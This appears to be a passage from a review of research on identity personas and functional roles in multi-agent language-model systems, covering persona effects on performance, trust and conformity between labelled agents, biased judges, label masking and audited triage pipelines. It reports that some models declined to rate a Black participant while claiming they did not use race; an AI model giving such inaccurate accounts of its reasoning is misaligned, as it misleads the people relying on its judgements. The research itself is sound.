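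Persona effects measured on one system are a poor guide to those on another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how 57 personal attributes shift the opinions and choices of small open-weight models in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They fitted a pattern of effects under one wording and tried to reuse it under another. In all six pairs of models, a newly fitted pattern predicted new answers better than a rescaled version of the old one. A designer who rewrites a persona prompt should therefore test it again.

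### When the agent has to act

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) tested personas on tasks that require a series of actions, instead of on questions. The agents did simulated household chores, shopped online to a customer's requirements, played a competitive card game, ran operating-system commands and queried databases. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The 23 personas covered gender, race or origin, religion and profession.

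The card game produced the largest changes. The table gives the scores for race and origin, with the average of the six personas added.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
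| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Average of the six | 67.4 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

The largest drop was 26.2 points, more than a third of the agent's score, when DeepSeek-V3 was "from Africa". Operating-system and database scores typically changed by only 2% to 5%. On household chores, DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat its baseline of 86.0 with all six of these personas.

Cao and colleagues see social stereotypes in some of the results. GPT-4o-mini's score on household chores fell to 88% of its baseline with a male persona and rose to 108% with a female one. Among professions, it scored lowest on chores as a labourer. But its highest score, 112%, came with a non-binary persona, which no familiar stereotype about housework predicts. Qwen3 scored highest on chores as a student, and its score fell as a software developer. A Christian persona cut DeepSeek-V3's card-game score from 71.2 to 48.5 but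 slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's.

In the card game, the models rank the personas in different orders, which suggests that they haven't absorbed the same stereotypes. "White" was DeepSeek-V3's best persona and Qwen3's worst. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.09, −0.26 and −0.43 for the three pairs. Six personas are too few to estimate these correlations well, but there is no sign of a shared ranking. "Black" and "from Africa" scored within 0.3 points of each other in two models but 20.6 points apart in DeepSeek-V3.

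General instability is the better reading, and the design can't rule out that much of it is unrelated to identity. Each persona came with a two-message opening: the user assigned the role, and the assistant offered to help with any questions. The baseline had no opening. Scores fell in 17 of the 18 card-game comparisons, by averages of 10.8, 12.3 and 13.6 points in the three models, as one would expect if the opening itself did damage. The offer to answer questions may have been a poor way to start a card game. Giving the baseline a neutral opening of the same length would have settled this.

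Chance could also explain the gap between the man and the woman, since the study gives one score per persona and task, with no margin of error. The household scores in the race and origin results are all multiples of two points, which suggests the test had 50 chores. If so, the gap is about five chores.

### Stereotype, imitation or distraction

A persona could lower accuracy in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

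| Explanation | Which agents should do worse | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped association | Those from groups that a stereotype casts as weak at the task | Losses that change with the stereotype from one task to the next |
| Imitation of presumed ability | Those whose persona implies less skill or schooling | Mistakes typical of such people, which disappear when the prompt states high ability |
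| Distraction | Any agent with irrelevant text in its prompt | Similar losses from a favourite colour or neutral filler |

Stereotypes and imitation can work together, because the model may imitate the low ability that a stereotype attributes to the persona. The 2023 results for ChatGPT-3.5 fit this explanation well. The stereotype appeared explicitly in its refusals, and adding a relevant profession to the persona reduced the performance loss. Distraction can't be the main cause of that loss, since the equally irrelevant persona "a human" didn't hurt performance.

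Imitation is easiest to detect on problems with a tempting wrong answer. When asked how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, many people say 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. A distracted agent could make any mistake, but one imitating a careless person should say 27. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight such problems and a personal profile that specified how reflective they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every problem correctly at every level of reflection. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro partly followed the assigned level and gave some of the tempting answers, though between 49% and 85% of their agents still got full marks on a given four-problem test, compared with under 10% of people. So some current models will imitate the mistakes of a less reflective person when a prompt describes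 one. The experiment doesn't show whether they would infer such a trait from race or gender.

Schooling has a weaker effect. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks and found that each additional level of education in the persona raised accuracy by 0.7 points. It also found good evidence that irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, reduce accuracy. In one case, the worst such detail lowered it by almost 30 points. Picking the worst of 12 names or six colours exaggerates the typical harm, but a regression over all the names and colours also showed a significant loss. Larger models were no more robust, and explicit instructions to ignore irrelevant details helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters.

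An experiment on the card game could separate the explanations by pairing each identity with a stated skill level, such as "a strong card player", and adding a neutral opening as a control. The likely cause would be presumed ability if stating high skill removed the loss, or distraction if the neutral opening caused the same loss.

### Weakened members of a team

If an identity persona changes an agent's competence, a team that looks diverse may contain members that perform worse than the same model without a persona. Suppose five agents each answer correctly 80% of the time, err independently and decide by majority vote. The group is then right 94.2% of the time. If personas cut two members' accuracy to 60%, the group's accuracy falls to 86.9%. Voting offsets part of the members' lost accuracy, but a pipeline may not, because a weak assessor at the first stage passes its errors to all the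 agents after it.

This is a calculation, and none of the experiments above tested a team. Real agents that share a model make many of the same mistakes, so the group would start from a lower accuracy. Discussion might also correct a weakened member's errors or spread them.

A persona can make an agent worse at its work without making it unfair to the people a panel decides about. A loan reviewer that misreads more applications because of its persona may misread men's and women's equally often. Its unreliability could still look like discrimination in a matched-pair test. If the invented lender approved the same borderline applicant 70% of the time instead of 90%, the share of pairs with different outcomes would rise from 18% to 42%, even though men and women would be equally likely to lose out. To show that a persona makes an agent unfair, researchers need to give the agent cases about people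 and check whether one group loses out more often.

Luz de Araujo and Roth gave their agents a questionnaire in which some questions supply enough information to identify the right person. When a question doesn't, the right answer is "unknown". They ranked all 193 prompts, including the paraphrases and the prompt without a persona. The Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Christian and woman personas each ranked first for low bias against their own group and last for accuracy on questions about it. That could happen if an agent avoided unflattering answers about its own group even when the text supported them. A designer who added such a persona to reduce bias and measured only bias would miss the errors.

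## How agents treat colleagues labelled by gender or race

Giving an agent an identity persona can change both how it performs and how other agents treat it. To measure the change in treatment, a researcher has to keep the agent's argument the same and change only the identity label attached to it.

### The same answer under different labels

Li, Liu and Feng ran such a test in *From Single to Societal*, using 2024 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used five gender personas (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four race personas (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic). In one task, agents discussed 455 graduate-level science questions. In the other, one agent supported or opposed a claim, and another tried to change its position. The 854 claims covered political, ethical and social issues, and none was explicitly about gender or race.

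The researchers generated all the opening answers and arguments in advance and swapped the personas between them, so each persona started with the right answer as often as with the wrong one. In the science task, equal numbers of agents started on each side, so neither side began with a majority that could sway the other. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) found that agents tend to follow majorities, and that how much they do so depends on the majority's size.

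The first experiment paired an agent that had a persona $p$ with a default agent that had none, for a single round. Trustworthiness is the share of $N$ cases in which the default agent switched to the other's position:

$$T(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{default agent adopts } p\text{'s position in case } i\big]$$

Insistence is the share of cases in which the agent with the persona did not switch to the default agent's position:

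$$I(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[p \text{ adopts the default agent's position in case } i\big]$$

When both agents have personas, the conformity rate measures how often the first, $p_1$, gives way to the second, $p_2$:

$$C(p_1 \to p_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases in which } p_1 \text{ adopts } p_2\text{'s position}}{N}$$

Across models and tasks, the highest- and lowest-scoring personas in a set differed by an average of 6.7 percentage points in trustworthiness and 4.7 in insistence.

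### Which labels gained trust

The table gives trustworthiness for four of the nine personas and for an agent with no label.

| Task | Model | No label | Man | Woman | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | GPT-4o | 67.9% | 71.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| Claims | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3% | 40.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% | 47.5% |
| Claims | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% |
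| Science | GPT-4o | 82.7% | 85.5% | 86.8% | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Science | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8% | 43.6% | 52.9% | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Science | DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 52.6% | 53.2% | 54.6% |

Li, Liu and Feng conclude that agents trust personas from advantaged groups less. The White persona scored lowest of the four race personas in every row. The pattern is weaker for gender. The man persona scored lowest of the five in four rows, but on science questions DeepSeek-V3 followed it more often than any other gender persona.

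Comparison with unlabelled agents suggests that most of the gender and race gaps on claims came from extra trust in women and Black personas, rather than distrust of men and White ones. All three models followed a "man" 1.3 to 3.7 points more often than an unlabelled agent, and a "woman" 5.0 to 9.1 points more often. They followed the Black persona 6.7 to 9.6 points more often than an unlabelled agent, and the White persona 1.5 to 3.7 points less often.

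Some of the science gaps are small enough to be chance. Even if a model trusts all five genders equally, its highest and lowest rates of trust will differ somewhat. If the 910 decisions per persona (each question once with the right opening answer and once with the wrong one) were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.8 points at DeepSeek-V3's level of trust. The observed gaps were smaller than chance would produce on this assumption, at 2.6 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 for GPT-4o. The true chance variation is probably lower because every persona faced the same questions, but neither gap is good evidence of a preference. The evidence for lower trust in men on science questions comes mainly from Gemini, which followed the man 9.3 points less often than the woman.

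The evidence from claims is stronger. The gaps between races were 9.6 to 12.9 points, and the difference between the most and least trusted personas was statistically significant at the 1% level in all three models.

To check whether the personas differed in competence, Li, Liu and Feng also had each one answer the science questions alone. They argue that accuracy varied too little to explain the bias. Gemini's accuracy did vary less than its trust, by 2.2 points across genders compared with 10.8 for trust. But DeepSeek-V3's accuracy varied more than its trust for both gender and race, and GPT-4o's did for gender.

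The one-round trust result doesn't depend on this comparison. The default agent read only an answer written in advance, so the persona's competence could not affect what the default agent read. Competence could affect insistence, because the agent with the persona makes the decision. It could also affect longer discussions, because that agent writes new messages.

### Insistence and shared identity

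Advantaged personas were less insistent in some tests but not in others, though the paper's abstract describes them simply as less insistent. On science questions, the White persona gave way more than any other racial persona on Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. But on claims, the White persona was the most insistent racial persona on Gemini, and the woman persona gave way the most of the five gender personas on both GPT-4o and Gemini.

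When both agents had personas, the effects of one agent's trustworthiness and the other's insistence were roughly additive. Among the gender personas in DeepSeek-V3's discussions of claims, the man (least insistent) adopted the position of the woman (most trusted) 78.8% of the time, while the trans woman (most insistent) adopted the position of the non-binary agent (least trusted) 71.8% of the time.

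Agents also conformed more often to colleagues who shared their persona, a pattern called in-group favouritism. On claims, the conformity rate between agents with the same persona was on average 6.3 percentage points above the rate for all pairs. The largest difference was for race on Gemini, where the rate was 46.0% for same-race pairs and 33.7% for all pairs. On science questions the average difference was 1.3 points, and Gemini's agents conformed slightly less often to colleagues of their own race.

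This kind of favouritism also appears with labels that carry no stereotypes, so it doesn't require beliefs about gender or race. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all endorsed the same wrong option. Without group labels, the models switched to that option 13.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned everyone to "Group Blue" or "Group Green", with no explanation, the rate was 16.4% for peers in the model's own group and 4.2% for peers in the other.

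When one colleague from the other group gave the correct answer, the model's conformity to a wrong majority from its own group rose to 21.4%, averaged over three kinds of group. In people, a dissenting colleague helps reduce conformity. Asking the model to reason step by step helped more, cutting conformity to 6.7% when colleagues had no group labels. The remaining differences between own-group and other-group majorities were mostly not significant.

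Richer personas produce favouritism too. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents that had answered a question correctly saw two peers defend different wrong answers. Only one peer's persona resembled the agent's own. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all adopted that peer's answer more often than the other's. GPT-4o's favouritism was stronger in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). These personas included occupations and interests, so an agent may have been following a peer with similar expertise rather than a similar social identity.

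### When the labels change the final answer

Li, Liu and Feng had agents discuss science questions for up to five rounds. Averaged over the models they studied, the woman persona's opening answer became the final consensus about 8 percentage points more often than the man's. For race, they compared the accuracy of the consensus when the White personas started with the right answer and when the Black personas did, using the same opening answers in both conditions.

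| Model | Who starts right | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | White | 57.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Black | 66.7% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | White | 50.5% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Black | 67.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | White | 61.1% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Black | 76.1% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

On GPT-4o, exchanging the race labels changed accuracy by 9 to 12 points. The group gave more weight to Black personas' answers whether they were right or wrong, so it was more accurate when those personas started with the right answer and less accurate when they started with a wrong one.

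With Gemini, pairs of agents did better when the Black persona started with the right answer, but groups of four and six did better when the White personas did. On claims, Gemini's Black personas had a 10-point advantage over its White ones when each tried to persuade an agent of the other race, and this advantage grew to 27 points with more persuaders. A result from two agents discussing one kind of question therefore does not reliably predict which label a larger group will favour.

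These percentages cover only discussions that reached a consensus. Two GPT-4o agents reached consensus in 61.3% of cases with one assignment of labels and 55.4% with the other, so the two accuracies may have been measured on somewhat different sets of questions.

### Judges who score labelled work

Labels can also influence how agents grade work. Mirza, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MALIBU Benchmark*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash write responses to scenarios such as coaching a fitness client. They then told a group of judge agents, which had personas of their own, that a person of a given gender, race or religion had written each response. The judges discussed the response and scored it from 0 to 10 on creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability. Both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave the same response higher scores on all four measures when it was labelled "female" than when it was labelled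 "male".

Race and religion had less uniform effects. GPT-4o mini gave responses labelled Hispanic or Black the highest ratings for accuracy and reliability. DeepSeek-V3 gave responses labelled "atheist" the lowest scores overall but the highest for creativity. The differences by gender and race were statistically significant, but even trivial differences can be when there are many scores, so the size of the difference matters more. In an earlier version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B gave responses labelled "female" 17% more points for creativity but only 3% more for quality.

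In a second phase, the judges saw two responses with different labels and picked the better one. GPT-4o mini's choices were close to even, with no group's win rate more than 6.25 points from the average, while DeepSeek-V3 showed stronger preferences. These choices are weaker evidence than the scores for a single, unchanged response, because the two responses differed slightly in wording and a judge could prefer one for reasons unrelated to its label.

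Neither phase included a single judge working without discussion, so MALIBU shows that a group of judges can respond to labels, but not whether discussion increased or reduced the bias.

### Social knowledge, safety training or wording

A model could favour women and Black personas because of what it learned about society from its training text. Li, Liu and Feng suggest a parallel with the public's growing distrust of elites. This fits the lower trust in White personas, but it doesn't explain why models followed a "man" more often than an unlabelled agent on claims. Stereotypes about science would predict more trust in men on science questions, but only DeepSeek-V3 showed this, and the difference could be due to chance.

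Safety training is a more plausible cause. Developers train models to avoid prejudice against disadvantaged groups, which could lead the models to favour those groups instead. In the earlier version of MALIBU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored "male" responses higher for efficiency and quality and "female" ones higher for creativity. GPT-4o mini, a later model from the same developer, scored "female" responses higher on all three. Mirza and colleagues read this as possible overcorrection, but the two models differ in much besides their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found a similar tendency when agents decided how much money to entrust to another player, with most models sending more to women than to men.

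In newer models, training against prejudice can have a less visible downside. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in a guessing game. Each model guessed which of two urns a coloured chip came from, relying partly on another participant's report of a second chip's colour. The model first rated the participant's reliability. A reliability of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because the participant is as likely to name the wrong colour as the right one.

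In the configuration with the widest gap, the model assigned 0.5, in effect declining to assess the participant, in 46% of sessions when the description was "Black" and 9% when it was "white". Yet when models did assess the participant, they trusted the Black one slightly more. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions in which the model declines and $d$ is the average reliability it assigns otherwise, the overall reliability is

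$$(1 - \pi)\,d + \pi \times 0.5$$

If $d$ is 0.82 for the Black participant and 0.80 for the white one, the decline rates above give overall figures of 0.67 and 0.77. A researcher who excluded the sessions where the model declined would find a small advantage for the Black participant and miss a larger disadvantage.

The models often justified declining by saying that they did not use race. They also reacted to particular words rather than to groups, mentioning race as a reason for "Black" but not for its Spanish translation "negro". Both patterns suggest a trained rule about sensitive vocabulary but don't prove it, because Arnold and colleagues tested only finished models. Running the same test on one model before and after its safety training would give clearer evidence.

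The prompt's wording could also matter. Li, Liu and Feng told each agent with a persona to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities, the same wording that produced stereotyped failures in ChatGPT-3.5. This could affect insistence, because the agent deciding whether to switch answers receives the instruction. It can't explain the one-round trust results, because there the deciding agent had no persona and the other agent's answer already existed.

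In the one-round tests on claims, the agents also had to state their position without giving reasons, which made them easier to persuade. This format may have enlarged the gaps, since reasoning removed most of the group effects in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. But it did not create all of them. In the longer discussions, where agents gave reasons, DeepSeek-V3's Black personas still persuaded White ones 20 points more often than the reverse in the first round. The wording used to introduce a colleague also matters. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, described earlier, only one of eight models consistently deferred more to peers labelled Black or Female.

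### Agents that abandon their own label

Agents may not keep an assigned identity throughout a discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, put GPT-3.5 Turbo agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss international relations. Each agent answered a survey question privately before and after the discussion. In collaborative discussions, agents claimed a nationality other than their own in about one message in 200. In one debate, the Spanish agent introduced itself as the French one. This happened less often when agents were told to defend their views, though the paper reports that rate inconsistently, as both 0.018% and one in 2,000.

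Changes of opinion were far more common. In debates, an agent that started as the only dissenter changed its private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes were to the group's answer. Some of these changes reflected ordinary instability, since 15% of agents changed their answers even when all five had started in agreement.

The first speaker often changed its opinion before anyone else had said anything, and did so more often in groups whose members' private opinions differed more. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the mere mention of the other participants' nationalities. The groups may instead have disagreed most on questions where the model was unsure, which would make the first speaker more likely to change its answer even with no one else present.

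GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiment still shows why researchers should check transcripts before attributing a result to a persona. If the "Spanish" agent speaks as a French one, its colleagues are no longer responding to the identity in its prompt.

### Removing the labels

If agents respond to labels, the obvious remedy is to hide them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested a version of this called response anonymisation, though the labels they hid were "self" and "peer", not genders or races. In an ordinary debate, the prompt marks which answer is the agent's own and which came from another agent. The anonymised prompt lists both answers in random order without these labels.

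A simple model of belief explains why this should work. Suppose an agent places a weight $\alpha$ on each possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After a disagreement, it adds $w_{\text{self}}$ to the weight on its own last answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to the weight on its peer's. If $S$ is the new total, the probability of adopting the peer's answer minus the probability of keeping its own is

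$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{S}$$

The first bracket reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects who gave the answer. Without labels the agent can't tell the two sources apart, so the added weights must be equal and the second bracket is zero. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the change in $\Delta$ that the labels cause:

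$$\text{IBC} = \Delta_{\text{labelled}} - \Delta_{\text{anonymous}} = \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}}}{S}$$

For example, suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on a third answer. If it adds 1 to its own and 3 to its peer's, the total is 10. It adopts the peer's answer with probability 0.5 and keeps its own with probability 0.4, so $\Delta$ is 0.1. If it instead adds 2 to each, it adopts the peer's answer with probability 0.4 and keeps its own with probability 0.5, so $\Delta$ is −0.1. The coefficient is 0.2. In the first case, the labels alone make the agent favour its peer's answer, which it initially gave less weight than its own.

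Choi and colleagues measured the coefficient for five open-weight models on four sets of questions. It was positive in 18 of the 20 cases, so labels usually made agents defer to their peers. The largest effect was on medical questions with Qwen2.5-32B, where anonymisation reduced $\Delta$ from 0.608 to 0.024. With anonymisation, agents abandoned right answers for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but corrected their own errors only 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

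The coefficient may reflect more than identity. The ordinary prompt put the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, and included an instruction to base the update on the "other agents' opinions". The anonymised prompt changed the order and that instruction along with the labels. An agent that ignored the labels but followed the instruction, or gave more weight to the last answer it read, would also have a positive coefficient.

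The closest test of hiding gender and race labels is by Lei and colleagues, who removed the persona descriptions from the messages that agents read. Favouritism towards similar peers fell close to zero in all three models. In Li, Liu and Feng's one-round test, hiding the label would necessarily eliminate the trust gap, because a "woman" and a "man" giving the same answer would look identical. It would not remove differences in insistence, since those come from the persona in the agent's own prompt. It also would not help if the agents identified themselves in their messages, as Baltaji and colleagues' agents did with openings such as "As the Bulgarian agent". A designer would have to remove those phrases too, or not assign the identity at all.

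Masking labels had little measurable effect in newer models. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) applied an adapted coefficient to groups of three agents rating political statements, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The labels here were the models' names. Hiding them only when agents read each other's ratings changed the coefficient by at most 0.018. Hiding them throughout the system changed it by 0.030 to 0.087, and the change was negative when the group mixed models. None of the changes was statistically significant. Dietrich argues that effects in different parts of the system cancel out, but noise is enough to explain the results, because in two of the four groups, repeating the same fully labelled run changed the result more than masking did.

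Hiding labels can also discard useful information, since a panel may have good reason to give a doctor's view more weight on a medical question. In Choi and colleagues' test, anonymisation reduced conformity to a "Doctor" and to a general "Assistant" by a third each, but the two were about equally accurate, so hiding the labels lost no information about expertise. A gender or race label does not indicate who is right on a science question, so hiding it is much easier to justify than hiding a functional role.

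When the labels have to stay, telling agents to ignore them has had mixed results. Of three prompt remedies that Lei and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, telling it to judge arguments only on their logic reduced favouritism most. In an urn game, Arnold and colleagues told their models to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, and the models then declined to assess most participants, including those with no description. This may be because GPT-4o had to choose an answer, whereas the models in the urn game could avoid judging the participant. Feedback worked better in the urn game. When the models played twelve rounds and learned after each one whether the report was true, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five configurations.

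## Splitting a decision among assessors, critics and auditors

Functional roles carry no social identity, so any effect they have on fairness has to come from the work the agent does. An agent early in the process can prevent a disparity by withholding irrelevant demographic details from the agents that decide. A critic can force a second look at a draft decision. An auditor can catch an unequal result, but somebody has to act on the audit to change that result.

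### A triage ward with nine agents

Arslan tests such a division of labour with a triage pipeline of four assessors, three allocators and two auditors. Patients arrive over time and compete for five or eight hospital beds. Each agent handles its stage in a separate call to GPT-4o-mini. In the comparison condition, the same model rates the patient, decides on the bed and audits its own decision in a single call. The patients come in matched pairs that differ only in nationality, religion, body type or an indirect clue such as phone brand. Arslan ran 192 episodes, varying the number of beds, the pattern of arrivals, and whether auditors could review one decision per time step or nearly all of them. Each condition had 1,152 pairs.

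The difference between the single agent's 6.9% rate of unequal outcomes and the pipeline's 6.1% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498), but it may also be real. The 95% confidence interval for the pipeline's effect ranges from an increase of 1.2 percentage points to a decrease of 2.8 points, or about two-fifths of the single agent's rate.

A standard calculation shows how small the study was for this purpose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 6.9% to 6.1% at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

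$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.069 \times 0.931 + 0.061 \times 0.939\right]}{(0.069 - 0.061)^2} \approx 14{,}900$$

pairs, about 13 times as many as it had. With 1,152 pairs, the chance of detecting a difference of that size was only about 12%. The pipeline would have had to cut unequal outcomes to about 4.2% for the study to have an 80% chance of noticing. The formula treats the two conditions as independent samples. Both used the same generated patients, so an analysis that exploited this could need fewer pairs.

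A larger sample would still not isolate the effect of the roles, because Arslan ran no multi-agent condition without them. The roles and the extra agents could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

### What the auditors noticed

The clearer result is that separate auditors flagged decisions far more often than a single agent checking its own. On each of five rules, the single agent flagged less than 1% of its decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. The rules covered discrimination, invented facts, misuse of beds, traceability and unnecessary sharing of demographic details. The separate auditors had both a different role and a fresh call to the model, whereas the single agent audited each decision in the same call that produced it. A second call with the same rules but no auditor role would show whether the role itself matters.

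Arslan reports no false-alarm rate, so more flags may not mean better auditing. If a pair counts as caught when either twin's decision is flagged, an auditor that flagged 57% of decisions at random would catch 82% of unequal pairs. The real auditors caught about the same share when they had time to review everything.

Even with separate auditors, 30.0% of unequal outcomes were noticed by neither allocators nor auditors. Arslan traced this mainly to coverage, the share of cases that an auditor reviewed. The table also includes a follow-up in which overloaded auditors first reviewed decisions that denied a bed or whose written reasons named a protected attribute. The numbers of pairs are inferred from the published percentages.

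| | Ample capacity | Overloaded, in order of arrival | Overloaded, riskiest first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 100.0% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Caught, among those reviewed | 81.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Never flagged | 18.4% | 43.8% | 20.8% |

The improvement in coverage from reordering the queue was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the fall in unnoticed cases was not (p = 0.092). Arslan concludes that overload reduces how much auditors see but not how well they judge it. The evidence on judgement is thin, since it rests on 21 reviewed pairs. The 95% interval around the 85.7% catch rate runs from about 65% to 95%, so overload could have harmed judgement considerably without the study detecting it.

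The follow-up used the same patients as the original overloaded runs but produced about 24 unequal pairs instead of 32. If auditors only flag decisions, the order in which they work shouldn't affect who gets a bed. The change is therefore probably random variation between runs, and the difference between 79 and 70 could be too.

### Flags that reversed nothing

Arslan describes the audits only as flagging decisions and reports no case in which a flag reversed one. The pipeline gave the twins different outcomes in 70 pairs, even though allocators or auditors had flagged 49 of them. If every flag had led to a successful correction, 21 unequal pairs would have remained, and the rate of unequal pairs would have fallen from 6.1% to 1.8%.

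Let $b$ be the rate of unequal outcomes before an audit, $c$ the share of them that auditors review, $j$ the share they catch among those reviewed, and $r$ the share of caught cases that somebody corrects. The rate after the audit is

$$b_{\text{after}} = b\,(1 - c\,j\,r)$$

When $r$ is zero, raising $c$ from 65.6% to 91.7% reveals more bias but doesn't reduce the number of patients treated unequally. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can create an inequality if they lead to a sound decision being reversed for only one twin.

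### What a single case can't reveal

An auditor who reads only one patient's file has nothing to compare it with, and *Disparity Laundering* (2026) shows how much such an auditor can miss. Wang, Wang and Yang gave teams of five agents 120 real emergency cases, each in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The agents first answered independently, then discussed the case for two rounds. A final step combined their answers into one decision, which included an urgency rating on a five-level scale.

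Each team used one of five open-weight models and one of four communication patterns. In all 20 combinations, Black patients received more urgent ratings on average than white patients with the same file. The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 levels, where 0.05 is equivalent to moving one Black patient in 20 up a level. Wang and colleagues count this as a harm even though it favours Black patients, because it makes scarce care depend on race instead of need.

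No individual file showed the disparity. In a rerun with two of the models, the agents also wrote their reasons. The final urgency differed between racial versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 written reasons behind those differences mentioned race. Searching the reasons for protected attributes, as was done for the reordered queue in Arslan's simulation, would have missed all 62 differences. An auditor can catch this kind of disparity only by running the whole system on two versions of a case and comparing the decisions, which doubles the computation.

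Fixes at the last step failed too. Wang and colleagues either added a fairness instruction to the combining step or removed every race word from its input. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels in any combination. The earlier agents had already seen the patient's race, and it still affected the result through their numerical urgency ratings. Asking every agent to recognize and correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

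Removing demographic details from every agent's file necessarily closes the gap, because the two versions become the same text. Accuracy stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues also showed each of the five agents a different version of the file, in which the patient was white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of unspecified race. When all the agents read one another's answers, the difference between the agent that saw a Black patient and the one that saw a white patient shrank by 67% to 94%. That figure measures agreement among the agents. However much they agreed, the final decision could not vary with the patient's actual race, because every patient was presented in the same five versions.

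### Withholding details from the agent that decides

Telling an agent to ignore a detail is a poor substitute for withholding it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured, in log-odds, how far including race and gender moved a model from the answer it gave without them. On that scale, a shift of 1.34 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

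| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case followed by a redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every remedy in the table moved the models further from their blind answers. A prompt can do this without increasing disparity, by shifting the answers for all groups together. Preferences between groups shrank somewhat under the instructions, though both models still favoured Black applicants.

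Dividing the labour worked better. When the models saw the answer of a separate copy that had read only a properly redacted case, they mostly adopted it. Their answers moved closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained. Redaction is the weak point. When the models were told to ignore race and gender and wrote their own requests to the copy, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of them and Qwen in 78%.

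In *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called MOMA around this idea. Given a question such as whether a cashier or a lawyer did well at school, a masking agent replaces the two occupations with neutral symbols. In a second variant, a balancing agent then restores the occupations and adds favourable adjectives to offset the stereotype, such as "knowledgeable" for the cashier. A task agent with no instructions about fairness answers the edited question.

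The table gives results for a fill-in-the-blank test. A stereotype score of 50 means the model chose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words equally often, and a higher language score means it chose nonsensical words less often. The three agents in the debate had no assigned roles, so the debate is a partial no-role comparison.

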